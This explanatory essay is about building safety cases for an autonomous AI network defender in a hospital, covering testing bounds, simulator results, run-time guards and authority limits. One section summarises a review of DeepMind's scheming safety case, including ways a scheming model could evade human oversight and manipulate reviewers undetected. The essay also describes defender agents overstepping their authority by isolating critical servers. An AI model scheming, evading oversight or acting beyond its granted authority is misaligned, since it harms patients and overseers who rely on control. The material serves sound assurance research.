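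An average rate also doesn't show whether errors happen together. A rate of 0.5 harmful errors a year could mean one wrongful isolation every two years, or a faulty update every 20 years that cuts off ten vital machines at once. The wards could probably manage the first with printed sheets, but the second might force the hospital to close its emergency department. The safety case therefore needs a limit on simultaneous errors as well as on the average rate.

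An automatic check that catches 90% of wrongful isolations would make up for all of the analyst's lost credit. The hospital has to measure that percentage on mistakes the agent really makes, because a check that is good at finding artificial errors may still miss real ones. The check must also avoid common-cause failure, in which it fails for the same reason as the agent. Suppose missing logs cause a fifth of the wrongful isolations, and the check misses all of these because it uses the same logs. If it catches 90% of the others, it catches 72% overall and leaves 1.4 harmful errors a year, almost three times the 0.5 that the hospital expected.

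Reconnecting an isolated server does not undo the harm if a patient has already missed a dose. But if a ward can work safely for an hour without the server, an analyst usually has time to reconnect it. The hospital can then claim some credit for human intervention in its safety argument again, but only for that hazard.

All of these figures can become outdated. The safety case assumes 500 decisions a year, complete logs, and wards that can work from printed sheets for an hour. For each assumption, the hospital needs a measurement, a threshold at which the assumption fails, and a plan for when it does. If a system regularly operates outside its intended conditions, the SCSC advises developers to change something, such as the requirements, the assumptions behind the tests or the operators' training. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based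 autonomy*, argue that some uncertainty will always remain in complex environments, so developers have to keep revising their assurance.

Monitoring that relies on counting harmful errors may reveal a problem too late. Suppose the automatic check stops working without anyone noticing, and harmful errors rise from 0.5 to five a year. If they occur at random, the chance of seeing none in the first three months is e^(−5/4), or about 29%. The hospital would find out sooner by regularly testing the check with known errors.

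The last claim has to justify the remaining risk. Suppose that, without automated defence, an attack would encrypt the records server once every two years. If the agent stops 80% of such attacks, it prevents 0.4 a year. If it also causes five harmful isolations a year, it reduces overall harm as long as encrypting the server once does more harm than 12.5 harmful isolations. At 0.5 harmful isolations a year, the threshold is 1.25. The hospital needs evidence on how often such attacks happen, how many the agent stops and how much each kind of outage harms patients.

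Comparing an agent with no defence at all can justify a very bad agent, because a successful attack may leave a hospital without its records for weeks. Almost any agent would seem better than that, even one that often disconnects unaffected wards, so the hospital needs a fairer comparison.

### The missing human baseline

Developers of self-driving cars can compare them with human drivers. In a slide deck on setting risk goals, Koopman (2023) lists this approach under the French abbreviation GAMAB, which means that a new system should be at least as good as an existing one. Even for driving, the baseline is uncertain. The United States recorded 36,096 road deaths in 2019, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, but these include deaths in crashes involving drunk drivers and people without seat belts. Koopman asks which driver, in which conditions and in which vehicle, should be the standard. A car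 that matched the 2019 rate would average about 0.11 deaths in a test of ten million miles, so a test with no deaths would show very little about whether the car met the standard.

Network defence has no comparable statistics, and for some attacks "as safe as a competent human" is not a useful standard. A competent human almost never stops a program that crosses the network in one minute, so an agent that stopped one such program in 100 would beat that standard, even if it disconnected many wards in the process. The comparison still makes sense for work that people can do, such as deciding whether last week's logins were suspicious. Even there, Hawkins and colleagues caution that people may tolerate a different level of risk from an autonomous system, so matching the safety of the system it replaces may not be enough.

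An absolute risk target needs no human baseline. The hospital could allow the agent at most 0.5 harmful isolations a year. Staff can count these, and a vendor knows what it has to achieve. But someone has to choose and justify the number, and a target for successful attacks is much harder to check because their frequency depends on what attackers do. A strict target could also lead the hospital to reject an agent that would have made patients safer.

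A comparison with no defence shows whether the agent does more good than harm, but it sets a low standard. Few hospitals would really leave their networks undefended if they rejected an agent. They would more likely rely on fixed playbooks. Suppose playbooks would stop 60% of the attacks on the records server and cause one harmful isolation a year:

| Defence | Successful attacks a year | Harmful isolations a year |
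|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 |
| Playbooks | 0.2 | 1 |
| Agent | 0.1 | 5 |

Compared with playbooks, the agent prevents 0.1 more attacks a year and causes four more harmful isolations. It is therefore the better choice only if a successful attack does more than 40 times as much harm as one of these isolations. The threshold was 12.5 times when the alternative was no defence, so an agent can be better than no defence but worse than playbooks.

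Simpler automation is usually the most realistic comparison for an agent, but the result depends on the attacks in the test. Staff write playbooks for attacks they already know, so playbooks have an advantage over the agent in a test based on past attacks and a disadvantage in one full of new attacks. An agent that beats a poor set of playbooks may still not be acceptably safe.

The hospital would do best to set an absolute limit on harmful isolations and also require the agent to outperform playbooks against the same simulated attacks. Koopman and Widen similarly want automated vehicles to meet several criteria at once, including not shifting risk onto vulnerable groups. That last criterion would rule out an agent that reduced total harm to patients by repeatedly disconnecting machines in intensive care.

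### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In a 2025 safety case for its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model with human employees. The case concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. Before a model under similar oversight could cause severe harm, it would need to understand its own situation and be as good as those people at hiding its actions. Tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities.

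Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining this argument. They wrote three counter-cases, each arguing that the safety case had not established its conclusion. The second attacks DeepMind's reliance on human oversight on five grounds:

- DeepMind did not specify who would review the model's work, what authority they would have, how quickly they could intervene or how they would shut the model down.
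- It did not demonstrate that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. The reviewers give three counterexamples: Knight Capital's trading loss, the faulty CrowdStrike update and a case at the French bank Société Générale.
- AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can review, and many copies of one model can make the same mistake.
- Companies save money by relaxing oversight, and people check AI less as they come to trust it.
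- Human reviewers are prone to automation bias, alert fatigue and manipulation. In DeepMind's own tests, models influenced people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike examples show that one mistaken change can cause enormous harm under ordinary oversight. They are weaker evidence about scheming, because nobody in either case was trying to deceive their colleagues. The reviewers accept that their counter-cases do not show that severe harm will occur. DeepMind had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions.

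They also rated the risk by severity, exposure and controllability, as car engineers do. The possible harm was severe, exposure could be high if staff across Google used the model, and controllability was uncertain because the model might get round its oversight. They concluded that the case needed much more rigorous evidence than DeepMind had published.

The first of the five grounds is the hardest to answer, because nobody can test oversight that the safety case does not describe. The hospital could fully describe its oversight of the drug-order server by stating who calls the analyst on shift, what the analyst may do and how long reconnection takes in drills.

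Barrett and colleagues also warn that oversight can become circular. If AI systems help write the monitoring and logging software later used to oversee AI, the oversight is no longer an independent safeguard. The hospital would have this problem if it let its agent maintain the log collectors. A mistake by the agent could then stop a server from sending its logs, and the missing logs would look like a quiet network to both the agent and the analysts checking its work.

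## What tests can show about an automated network defender

In the last section, the hospital had to show that its agent wrongly isolates a vital machine in no more than 0.1% of decisions. Suppose the agent makes n decisions without an error. If its true error rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

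p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An agent with a higher error rate than this would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report that none of their patients had a complication. A surgeon with 60 such patients can rule out only a complication rate above about 5%.

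To show an error rate no higher than 0.1%, the agent needs to make about 3,000 decisions without an error, which would take six years at the hospital's 500 a year. If it makes one error, it needs about 4,700 decisions in total, which would take more than nine years. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22% chance of making 3,000 decisions without an error.

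Twelve hospitals could pool their records to collect 3,000 decisions in six months, but only if their networks were similar. The decisions also have to be independent. If a wrong clock setting leads to 40 similar decisions in one night, they count as closer to one trial than to 40.

### Two results from 1993

Aircraft engineers faced a much harder version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

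They also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug they found and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no other information should believe about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

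t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An agent that has run without error for some time therefore has a 50% chance of running without error for the same length of time again. After six error-free years, the hospital's agent would have an 86% chance of an error-free seventh year, but only a 50% chance of six more error-free years. This is consistent with the 3/n bound, because an agent that only just met the 0.1% target would make about three errors in 3,000 decisions.

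The hospital's target is far less strict than the one for aircraft. Butler and Finelli's calculations also show that testing is more practical for a system that handles few inputs, if engineers can test each input quickly. The hospital's agent makes fewer than two of these decisions a day, and a simulator might run 3,000 in an afternoon. But an analyst would still have to judge whether each decision was correct, which would take 750 hours at 15 minutes each.

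Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their earlier paper and made the same point. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the way it checks the answers. The two also wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it, rejecting the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit.

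### Why network defence breaks the assumptions

The 3/n bound applies only if the tests represent the conditions in which the agent will work. An attacker can create conditions that the tests left out. If malware has information that a defensive agent may be present, Kott expects it to look for the agent and try to destroy it. A test in which the attacker ignores the agent therefore misses one of the main ways the agent could fail.

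Networks also change for reasons unrelated to attacks. Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. If a hospital measures an agent's error rate and then buys a new scanner or takes over a clinic, the measured rate may no longer apply.

The agent changes too, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, with no limit to how much worse this can make the program. On a strict view, the count of error-free decisions restarts after every update. If the vendor updates the agent each month, the agent makes only about 42 decisions between updates, and the upper bound on its error rate never falls below about 7%. The vendor could argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence valid, but this is hard to show for an agent built on a language model,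 because retraining can change its behaviour in cases nobody meant to affect.

Often nobody learns what the correct decision was. If the agent isolates a laptop and nothing else happens, it may have stopped an intruder or cut off a healthy machine, and the isolation may have ended the activity that would have shown which. A missed intruder may stay hidden for months. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the agent's errors, the hospital needs 3,750 apparently error-free decisions instead of 3,000, and it would first have to find out what percentage of errors reviewers recognise.

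A NATO workshop considered some of these problems in 2017. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) expected autonomous agents to introduce new kinds of error. They hoped that better test methods would give informal guarantees of an agent's behaviour, and suggested that three differently built agents could vote on each action. They also noted that legal and institutional restrictions often prevent researchers from getting real operational data.

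Having several agents vote does not remove the need for long tests. If three agents were each wrong in 1% of decisions and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong in only 0.03%. But Littlewood and Strigini reported experiments in which separately written programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so combining them reduced errors much less than independence would imply.

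### Contests in finding and repairing flaws

In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven machines competed without human help to find flaws in a shared set of programs, patch their own copies and attack their rivals' copies. DARPA scored the machines on disruption as well as security, so a machine lost points if its patch slowed a program or broke one of its functions. Installing a patch also took the program offline for a round.

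The winner, Mayhem, held its lead even though it stopped working properly for part of the contest. It then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last. The contest programs ran on a deliberately simple operating system, and the machines repaired software, which is a different task from containing an intruder on a network.

DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge tested systems that used language models. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems together found 54 and patched 43 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. A patch had to fix the flaw without breaking the software, so the scoring covered one kind of disruption, but no attacker was trying to defeat the systems.

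ExCyTIn-Bench, which Microsoft and university researchers published in 2025, is closer to an analyst's work. Language models searched security logs to answer questions about staged attacks, and the best model in the first published results averaged 0.368 out of 1. Models have improved a great deal since. The benchmark tests only investigation, so it does not measure whether a model would wrongly disconnect a healthy machine.

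There are far fewer public results on language models that choose how to contain an active attacker. Most of the evidence on containment comes from agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score.

### Simulated networks

The CAGE challenges are public contests in which such agents defend simulated networks. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) explains that the first two used a small company network and the third used a network of drones. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the first winner trained one defender against each of two scripted attackers, and a third program to choose between the defenders.

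*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a winning entry's scores, averaged over 1,000 games for each attacker and length of game. In games of 100 steps, the entry lost 8.09 points against one attacker and 4.58 against the other. A defender loses ten points for every step in which an attacker controls the most important server, so these are very good results, but they cover only two attackers. A review, *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023), notes that the training did not include enough kinds of attack for the winning agents to learn to handle a wider range.

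The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, has a larger company network and a team of defending agents. The score falls when simulated users lose work or cannot reach a service, and when the attacker does damage. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested the challenge's two standard defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, over 100 games each. Against the usual scripted attacker, KEEP lost about 187 points a game and H-MARL Expert about 136.

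They then changed the attacker's priorities without giving it any new actions. The attacker took full control of machines sooner, returned more often to machines it already controlled, and spent more of its time doing damage there. KEEP's loss rose to about 1,116 points and H-MARL Expert's to about 843, each roughly six times its original loss. A hospital that relied on the original scores would have had no warning of this increase.

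CAGE 4 penalises some wrongful disruption. It deducts one point whenever a defender rebuilds a machine from a clean copy, whether or not an intruder was on the machine, and these deductions made up 41% of KEEP's loss. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its rebuilds were correct. But the deduction is the same for an office computer as for a vital server.

The scores are also noisy, because the defenders choose some of their actions at random. Rice and colleagues estimate that a 100-game average for KEEP has a standard error of 6.3 points. Only 4.65 points separated the top two entries in the original contest, so their order may have been luck.

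A flaw in a test can also make human oversight look worse than it is. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that had correct information on which machines the attacker controlled and ordered the defenders to rebuild them. The simulator silently discards an order sent to a busy agent but still deducts points for the rebuild. Against the usual attacker, the supervisor seemed to make H-MARL Expert about 24 points worse. This apparent harm disappeared when the supervisor waited until each agent was free.

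The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence research ran from March 2022 to March 2025 with government defence funding. *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), by Frazer-Nash, the company that led the research, describes reinforcement-learning agents, trials of human-machine teamwork with military users, and what it calls the first demonstration of autonomous defence on a representative military industrial control system. The article gives no scores or description of the attackers, and does not say whether anyone counted wrongful disruption. In a safety case, the article could serve as evidence that such a demonstration is possible, but not that the agents are reliable.

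### From the simulator to a working network

Simulators often give an agent information that a real network would not, such as a flag showing whether an intruder controls a machine. They can also contain mistakes. *CybORG++* (2024) lists bugs in the second CAGE challenge, including one that hid some attacks from the defender, so an agent trained there would have learned to defend a network with a fault that exists only in the simulator.

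Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, measured how much worse an attacking agent can perform when it moves from one simulator to another. One agent won 99.1% of games in the simulator where it trained and 47.4% in a different one, even after the researchers had translated its inputs and actions. Another translation method reduced the gap, but mainly because the agent did worse in the original simulator, winning 60.5% of games there and 45.2% in the new one. The figures do not apply directly to defenders, but they show that a high score may depend heavily on one simulator's design.

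The most informative test of automated defenders comes from Sweden. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues trained agents in a simulator and then tested them on a cyber range, a network of real operating systems built for security exercises. The range had 37 virtual machines, whereas earlier tests of this kind had used fewer than ten. Software simulated ordinary users sending email and opening files, while an automated attacker tried for two hours to take over machines. The defender could shut down a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

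The researchers ran 134 of these two-hour sessions with automated defenders or no defence. They also asked five people with experience of analysing logs to do the same job. Each defender's total cost included both the machines the attacker took over and the service lost through the defender's own actions. One version of the attacker explored the network widely, while the other took a direct route to a payroll server. The average costs with simulated users present were as follows (lower is better):

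| Defender | Exploring attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule that acts on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Trained agent | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with some false alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Doing nothing against the direct attacker was less harmful overall than using any of the automated defenders. The defenders stopped intrusions, but false alerts led them to disconnect too many healthy machines. The defender trained with false alerts did much better than the one trained without them, which suggests the cleaner simulation left out something important.

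The ranking also depends on how heavily the hospital weighs an intrusion against lost service. Based on the published averages, the better agent would match doing nothing against the direct attacker only if intrusions counted about 3.4 times as much. Against the exploring attacker, it would still be better than doing nothing if intrusions counted only three quarters as much.

People had the lowest costs against the exploring attacker, but against the direct one their costs were about the same as doing nothing. These averages are rough because only two people faced the exploring attacker and three faced the direct one. The attack also took about two hours, which gave them time to think, so the test gives little evidence of how people would do against an attack that crosses the network in a minute.

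The cyber range differed from a hospital in that its users followed schedules, its attacker was one software tool, and nobody's treatment depended on its machines. Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses a defender trained by reinforcement learning to choose responses on its live network, so researchers have no operating record to compare with these tests.

### Running the agent in shadow

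A hospital can test the agent on its own network by running it in shadow mode. The agent receives live data and records what it would do, while analysts make and carry out the decisions. The test includes the everyday activity of real staff and equipment, which a simulator has to imitate, and a wrong recommendation does no harm as long as the analysts do not follow it.

Shadow running is a good way to find isolations that would have been wrong. Suppose the agent recommends isolating the imaging server during the overnight transfer of scans, and the analysts leave it connected. By the next morning, they can usually tell whether the transfer was harmless. But shadow running cannot show how the wards would have coped if the agent had cut the server off.

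An agent's overall rate of agreement with analysts can be misleading. If analysts isolate a machine in ten of 1,000 alerts, an agent that never recommends isolation agrees with them 99% of the time. The hospital should instead calculate how many of the ten isolations the agent also recommended, and how many of its recommendations proved correct. Analysts should record their decision before they see the agent's, because automation bias would otherwise increase agreement. Even then, the agent and the analysts may agree on a wrong decision because both lack the same logs.

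Human review can also make a tool look more reliable than it is. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) gives the example of XBOW, an AI system that looks for software flaws and topped a public leaderboard for reporting them. Its makers described it as fully autonomous, but their staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. The leaderboard therefore measured the tool and its reviewers together. A hospital would make the same mistake if it judged its agent only by the recommendations that analysts accepted.

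Agreement with human analysts cannot validate an agent's decisions when the analysts could not have decided in time. If a program spreads through the network in one minute, the analysts have no decision to compare with the agent's. They can review the logs afterwards, but they then have hours of hindsight that the agent lacked when it decided in seconds. Even then, they may be unable to tell whether the agent was right if it acted on a combination of hundreds of weak signals.

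Shadow running also records only how the agent responds to an attack in which the intruder never has to react to the agent's actions. If the agent had isolated the reception computer, the intruder might have switched to a stolen account, and the agent would have faced a different problem.

Engineers can test an automated defender by staging attacks on a copy of the network. Because they launch the attacks themselves, they know which machines have been reached and can judge the defender's decisions without relying on an analyst's opinion. They can also let the defender act and see how the attack changes. However, the results cover only the attacks they thought to stage.

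### Claims that the evidence can support

Disproving a claim about the agent takes much less testing than supporting one. If the agent isolates a machine that should be beyond its reach even once, its authority is not limited as claimed. Similarly, a result like the one against Nyberg and colleagues' direct attacker would undermine the claim that not acting is worse than acting.

A favourable result can show, for example, that the agent did less harm than playbooks against 50 staged attacks on a copy of the hospital's network. Nobody knows how closely those attacks resemble what intruders will try next, so the result does not establish that the agent will stop 80% of real attacks on the records server.

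Shadow running can support a modest claim about the rate of wrongful isolations during ordinary activity. The hospital could show a rate below 1% with about 300 error-free decisions, which would take a little over seven months to collect. It cannot use the same records to claim that the agent rarely misses an attack, because they contain few real attacks and may include some that nobody noticed.

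The hospital can reach its 0.1% target with far fewer trials if it also tests an automatic check on the agent. If the check catches all 30 of 30 known errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 10% on the share it misses. With the agent's error rate below 1%, fewer than one decision in 1,000 would then be a harmful error. The hospital would need about 330 successful trials instead of 3,000, but its confidence in the combined figure would be slightly below 95%.

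The 30 errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, and 300 error-free decisions contain no examples of such errors. Engineers could produce some by cutting off logs, changing clocks or imitating an overnight transfer until the agent makes a mistake, and then see whether the check stops the mistake.

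## Limits on action, safe states and automatic fallback

The automatic check on the hospital's agent is a guard, meaning a simple, separately built mechanism that blocks or replaces an unsafe action without waiting for a person. A guard can work as fast as the agent, so it is useful even when the response window is too short for an analyst to act. Engineers can also keep a guard small enough to examine completely, which they cannot do with an agent.

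In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture. It has a capable controller that nobody can prove safe, a simple controller that engineers have proved safe, and a switch between them. The capable controller runs the system, but the switch hands control to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover it.

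In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove this for a fast one. They run the fast program, let it reorder the items but not alter them, and check that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

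A containment decision is much harder to check, since the hospital may never learn whether an isolated laptop was infected. Similarly, engineers often cannot tell whether a command to an aircraft is correct. Sha proposes checking whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. He cites the Boeing 777, which has complex flight-control software and a simpler second controller based on the one Boeing had used in the 747 for over 25 years. The complex software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the simpler controller can handle.

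### The switching condition

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets every safety limit. A state is recoverable if the simple controller, starting there, can keep the system safe from then on. The switch hands over to the simple controller when

F(x, u) ∉ R

where x is the current state, u is the command that the capable controller proposes, F(x, u) is the predicted next state, and R is the set of recoverable states.

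*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, this is 25 metres. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car travels two metres between checks, so the switch has to start braking 27 metres from the wall.

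Engineers have to prove three things about such a design:

- The simple controller keeps the system safe from every state in R.
- The prediction of the next state is accurate, or the safety margin covers its error and the delay between checks.
- The switch and the simple controller always run on time, and no fault in the capable controller can corrupt them.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that a fault in the operating system can crash the switch or the simple controller, leaving the system unprotected. An intruder in the hospital's network could cause such a crash deliberately, so the switch should run on separate equipment that neither the agent nor ordinary administrator accounts can change.

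The safety proof covers the guard, so nobody has to prove that the capable controller is safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't need to repeat the proof when that controller changes. The proof would remain valid after each of the monthly updates that kept resetting the hospital's count of error-free decisions. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the capable controller, and don't intend the guard to replace that confidence.

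Engineers call this approach run-time assurance because it checks and corrects a system during operation. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) gives aircraft developers a framework for applying it to functions they cannot assure during design.

### A guard for a human pilot

The capable but unproven controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor, flying nearby, called three times for him to recover. A guard called Auto GCAS predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up. The instructor had seen the danger in time but could not control the student's aircraft.

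According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. For example, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore made it wait until within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment to avoid a collision, when a pilot aware of the danger would already have pulled up.

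Managers might also remove a hospital safeguard that stopped an operation by mistake. But Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because engineers can calculate when that moment is. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that how well a switching rule works depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable states. The switch intervenes needlessly if they include too few states and too late if they include too many.

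Designers must also decide when the capable controller gets control back. If it gets control back as soon as the system is safe again, control may pass back and forth repeatedly. A "latched" design waits for a separate condition, such as a person's decision. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead uses the time between switches to decide when the system is stable enough to switch back. The hospital needs a latch to stop an agent from isolating the drug-order server again ten minutes after someone reconnects it. Once the switch has reconnected a server, the agent should not be able to isolate it again until a person allows it.

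### Safe states for a hospital network

For a network, the simple controller can be a short set of playbooks, and engineers can prove some facts about what these playbooks do. For example, if the wards can work safely without the drug-order server for 60 minutes and reconnecting it takes ten, the switch to the playbooks has to start within 50 minutes of the server being disconnected. This rule requires only a clock and a list of disconnected machines.

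Engineers cannot prove that a playbook will stop an intruder, because no equation predicts what the intruder will do next. The hospital can therefore get only a weak guarantee about how far an attack spreads, though it can get a strong one about how much the agent disrupts. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar problem with self-driving cars. Engineers can assure a simple guard that uses no AI, but it may intervene crudely. Using AI to understand the car's surroundings may make the guard respond more smoothly, but then nobody can assure it to the same standard. Engineers would have the same difficulty assuring a hospital guard that had to judge whether a server was infected.

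A safe state is a condition that a system can enter after a failure and in which the remaining risk is acceptable. A car can often reach one by stopping. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but it can circle safely until its fuel runs low. A hospital cannot simply stop either, because its patients still need care while the network is down. Isolating a server protects its data but can stop that care, while leaving it connected exposes the data.

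No single safe state suits the whole network. The hospital might choose these:

| Asset | Harm if isolated | Harm if left fully connected | Possible safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing computer | A clerk loses part of a morning | An attack can spread from it | Isolated |
| Bedside monitor | Nurses may miss an alarm | An intruder can attack other machines from it | Connected only to the ward's nurses' station |
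| Drug-order server | Wards have to use printed sheets | An intruder may change or encrypt orders | Connected only to the pharmacy and wards |
| Records server | Doctors lose test results and histories | An intruder may steal or encrypt records | Isolated, with a separate read-only copy for the wards |
| Directory servers | Staff cannot log in | An intruder may create accounts | Running, with changes to accounts blocked |

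Security staff cannot fill in this table alone, because they may not know how long a ward can manage without a machine. The answer can also change with the time of day. Isolating the imaging server may be acceptable at three in the morning on most nights, but not while a surgeon is waiting for a scan.

Some safe states are also safe only for a limited time. Printed drug sheets become dangerous once doctors have changed enough prescriptions, so the playbook has to cover what happens after 60 minutes. The next step might be to restore a limited connection or to start a full paper procedure that staff have practised.

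The hospital has to rehearse each safe state to find out whether it works. Suppose staff test the restricted connection for the drug-order server and find that nobody on the wards can log in, because the server checks passwords with a directory server and the playbook has blocked that connection. In a real incident, the restriction would have protected the data but stopped the orders. A rehearsal also shows whether reconnection really takes ten minutes. Staff need to repeat the rehearsal when the network changes.

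### The SecODD proposal

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose a framework for deciding when an agent in a security centre may act. They borrow the idea of an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which an automated car may drive itself. Their version sets authority limits along four dimensions and includes this example for a company:

| Dimension | Within the agent's authority | Outside it |
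|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines outside live production, and test accounts | Powerful production accounts, and services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, and approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software deployments and periods when staff may not make changes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets |
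| Actions | Observe, alert, slow traffic and isolate one machine | Cancel credentials across the organisation, or change rules that affect several customers |

An action must satisfy all four dimensions. The limits can change with the situation. For example, strong signs of ransomware and a recent integrity check could temporarily allow the agent to isolate a production machine. A hospital could not copy the example limits directly, because nearly all its important servers hold sensitive personal data and the agent could do very little to protect them without advance authorisation.

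The agent is always in one of four control states:

- **Advisory:** the agent proposes an action and a person decides.
- **Reversible automated:** the agent acts alone, but only where staff can undo the action within a set time.
- **High-impact automated:** the agent takes serious actions that people have authorised in advance, and they must review each one afterwards.
- **Halt:** the agent is suspended and keeps only a minimum of authority.

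Kang and colleagues measure human oversight with an intervention probability:

P_int(s, t) = Pr(a qualified person overrides the agent within τ | state s, time t)

Here τ is the time allowed for an override. If τ is no longer than the response window, this measure is very close to P(T < W), the test of whether a person can act within that window. For the drug-order server, with τ set at 60 minutes, the hospital's figure would range from 99% when an analyst is free to 29% at 7.6 alerts an hour. Kang and colleagues would estimate the measure partly from records of when staff acknowledge an alert, but the hospital should count only completed overrides.

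The hospital could also tie the agent's authority to the probability P_int, allowing high-impact actions only while P_int is above 90% and otherwise limiting the agent to giving advice. However, an intruder could then stop the agent from acting by flooding the analysts with false alerts. Falling back on playbooks with tight limits would be safer, because they can still contain an attack when no analyst is free.

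The framework has four engineering requirements. The agent must not be able to rewrite the logs of its decisions. A qualified person must be able to understand and override an action in time. Staff must have rehearsed a procedure for undoing each reversible action, called a rollback. If the rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act alone until staff have tested the rollback again. An operator must be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels, and halting it must not open new ways to attack the network. At the hospital, one channel could be the analysts' console and the other a separate link that lets network engineers cancel the agent's credentials. That link should not depend on the directory servers, since an intruder may have disabled them.

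Kang and colleagues also list seven conditions an organisation must meet to show that it took proper care. It must declare the agent's limits, provide for human approval, get independent tests, keep tamper-evident logs, install safety updates on time, rehearse overrides and rollbacks, and report incidents. An incident's review score rises if the agent acted outside the limits, if P_int was low or if the organisation failed one of these conditions. Investigators can use the score to decide where to look, but it does not calculate damages.

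### A file migration mistaken for ransomware

In one SecODD scenario, which resembles the hospital's overnight transfer of scans, an agent mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware. It detects many files being renamed on a critical server, which is a common sign of such an attack. The agent then shuts down a service that customers are using by isolating the server, ending users' sessions and freezing an account that the service needs.

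In a hypothetical audit by Kang and colleagues, the logs are complete, the override is quick enough and the rollback works. The agent's action fails only the test of authority limits, because nobody had added the migration to them. Kang and colleagues recommend that the agent only give advice when information about planned changes is missing, that it need two independent signs of ransomware before acting, and that it lose its authority over a type of asset after repeated false alarms.

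Staff successfully reversed the action, but the outage had already affected customers. The scenario also shows that a time limit works only if the agent, or the guard enforcing the limit, has access to staff's plans. The hospital's calendar of planned changes therefore becomes part of its safety system. An intruder could cause a wrongful isolation by deleting an entry, or could add a false migration and then encrypt files without the agent intervening.

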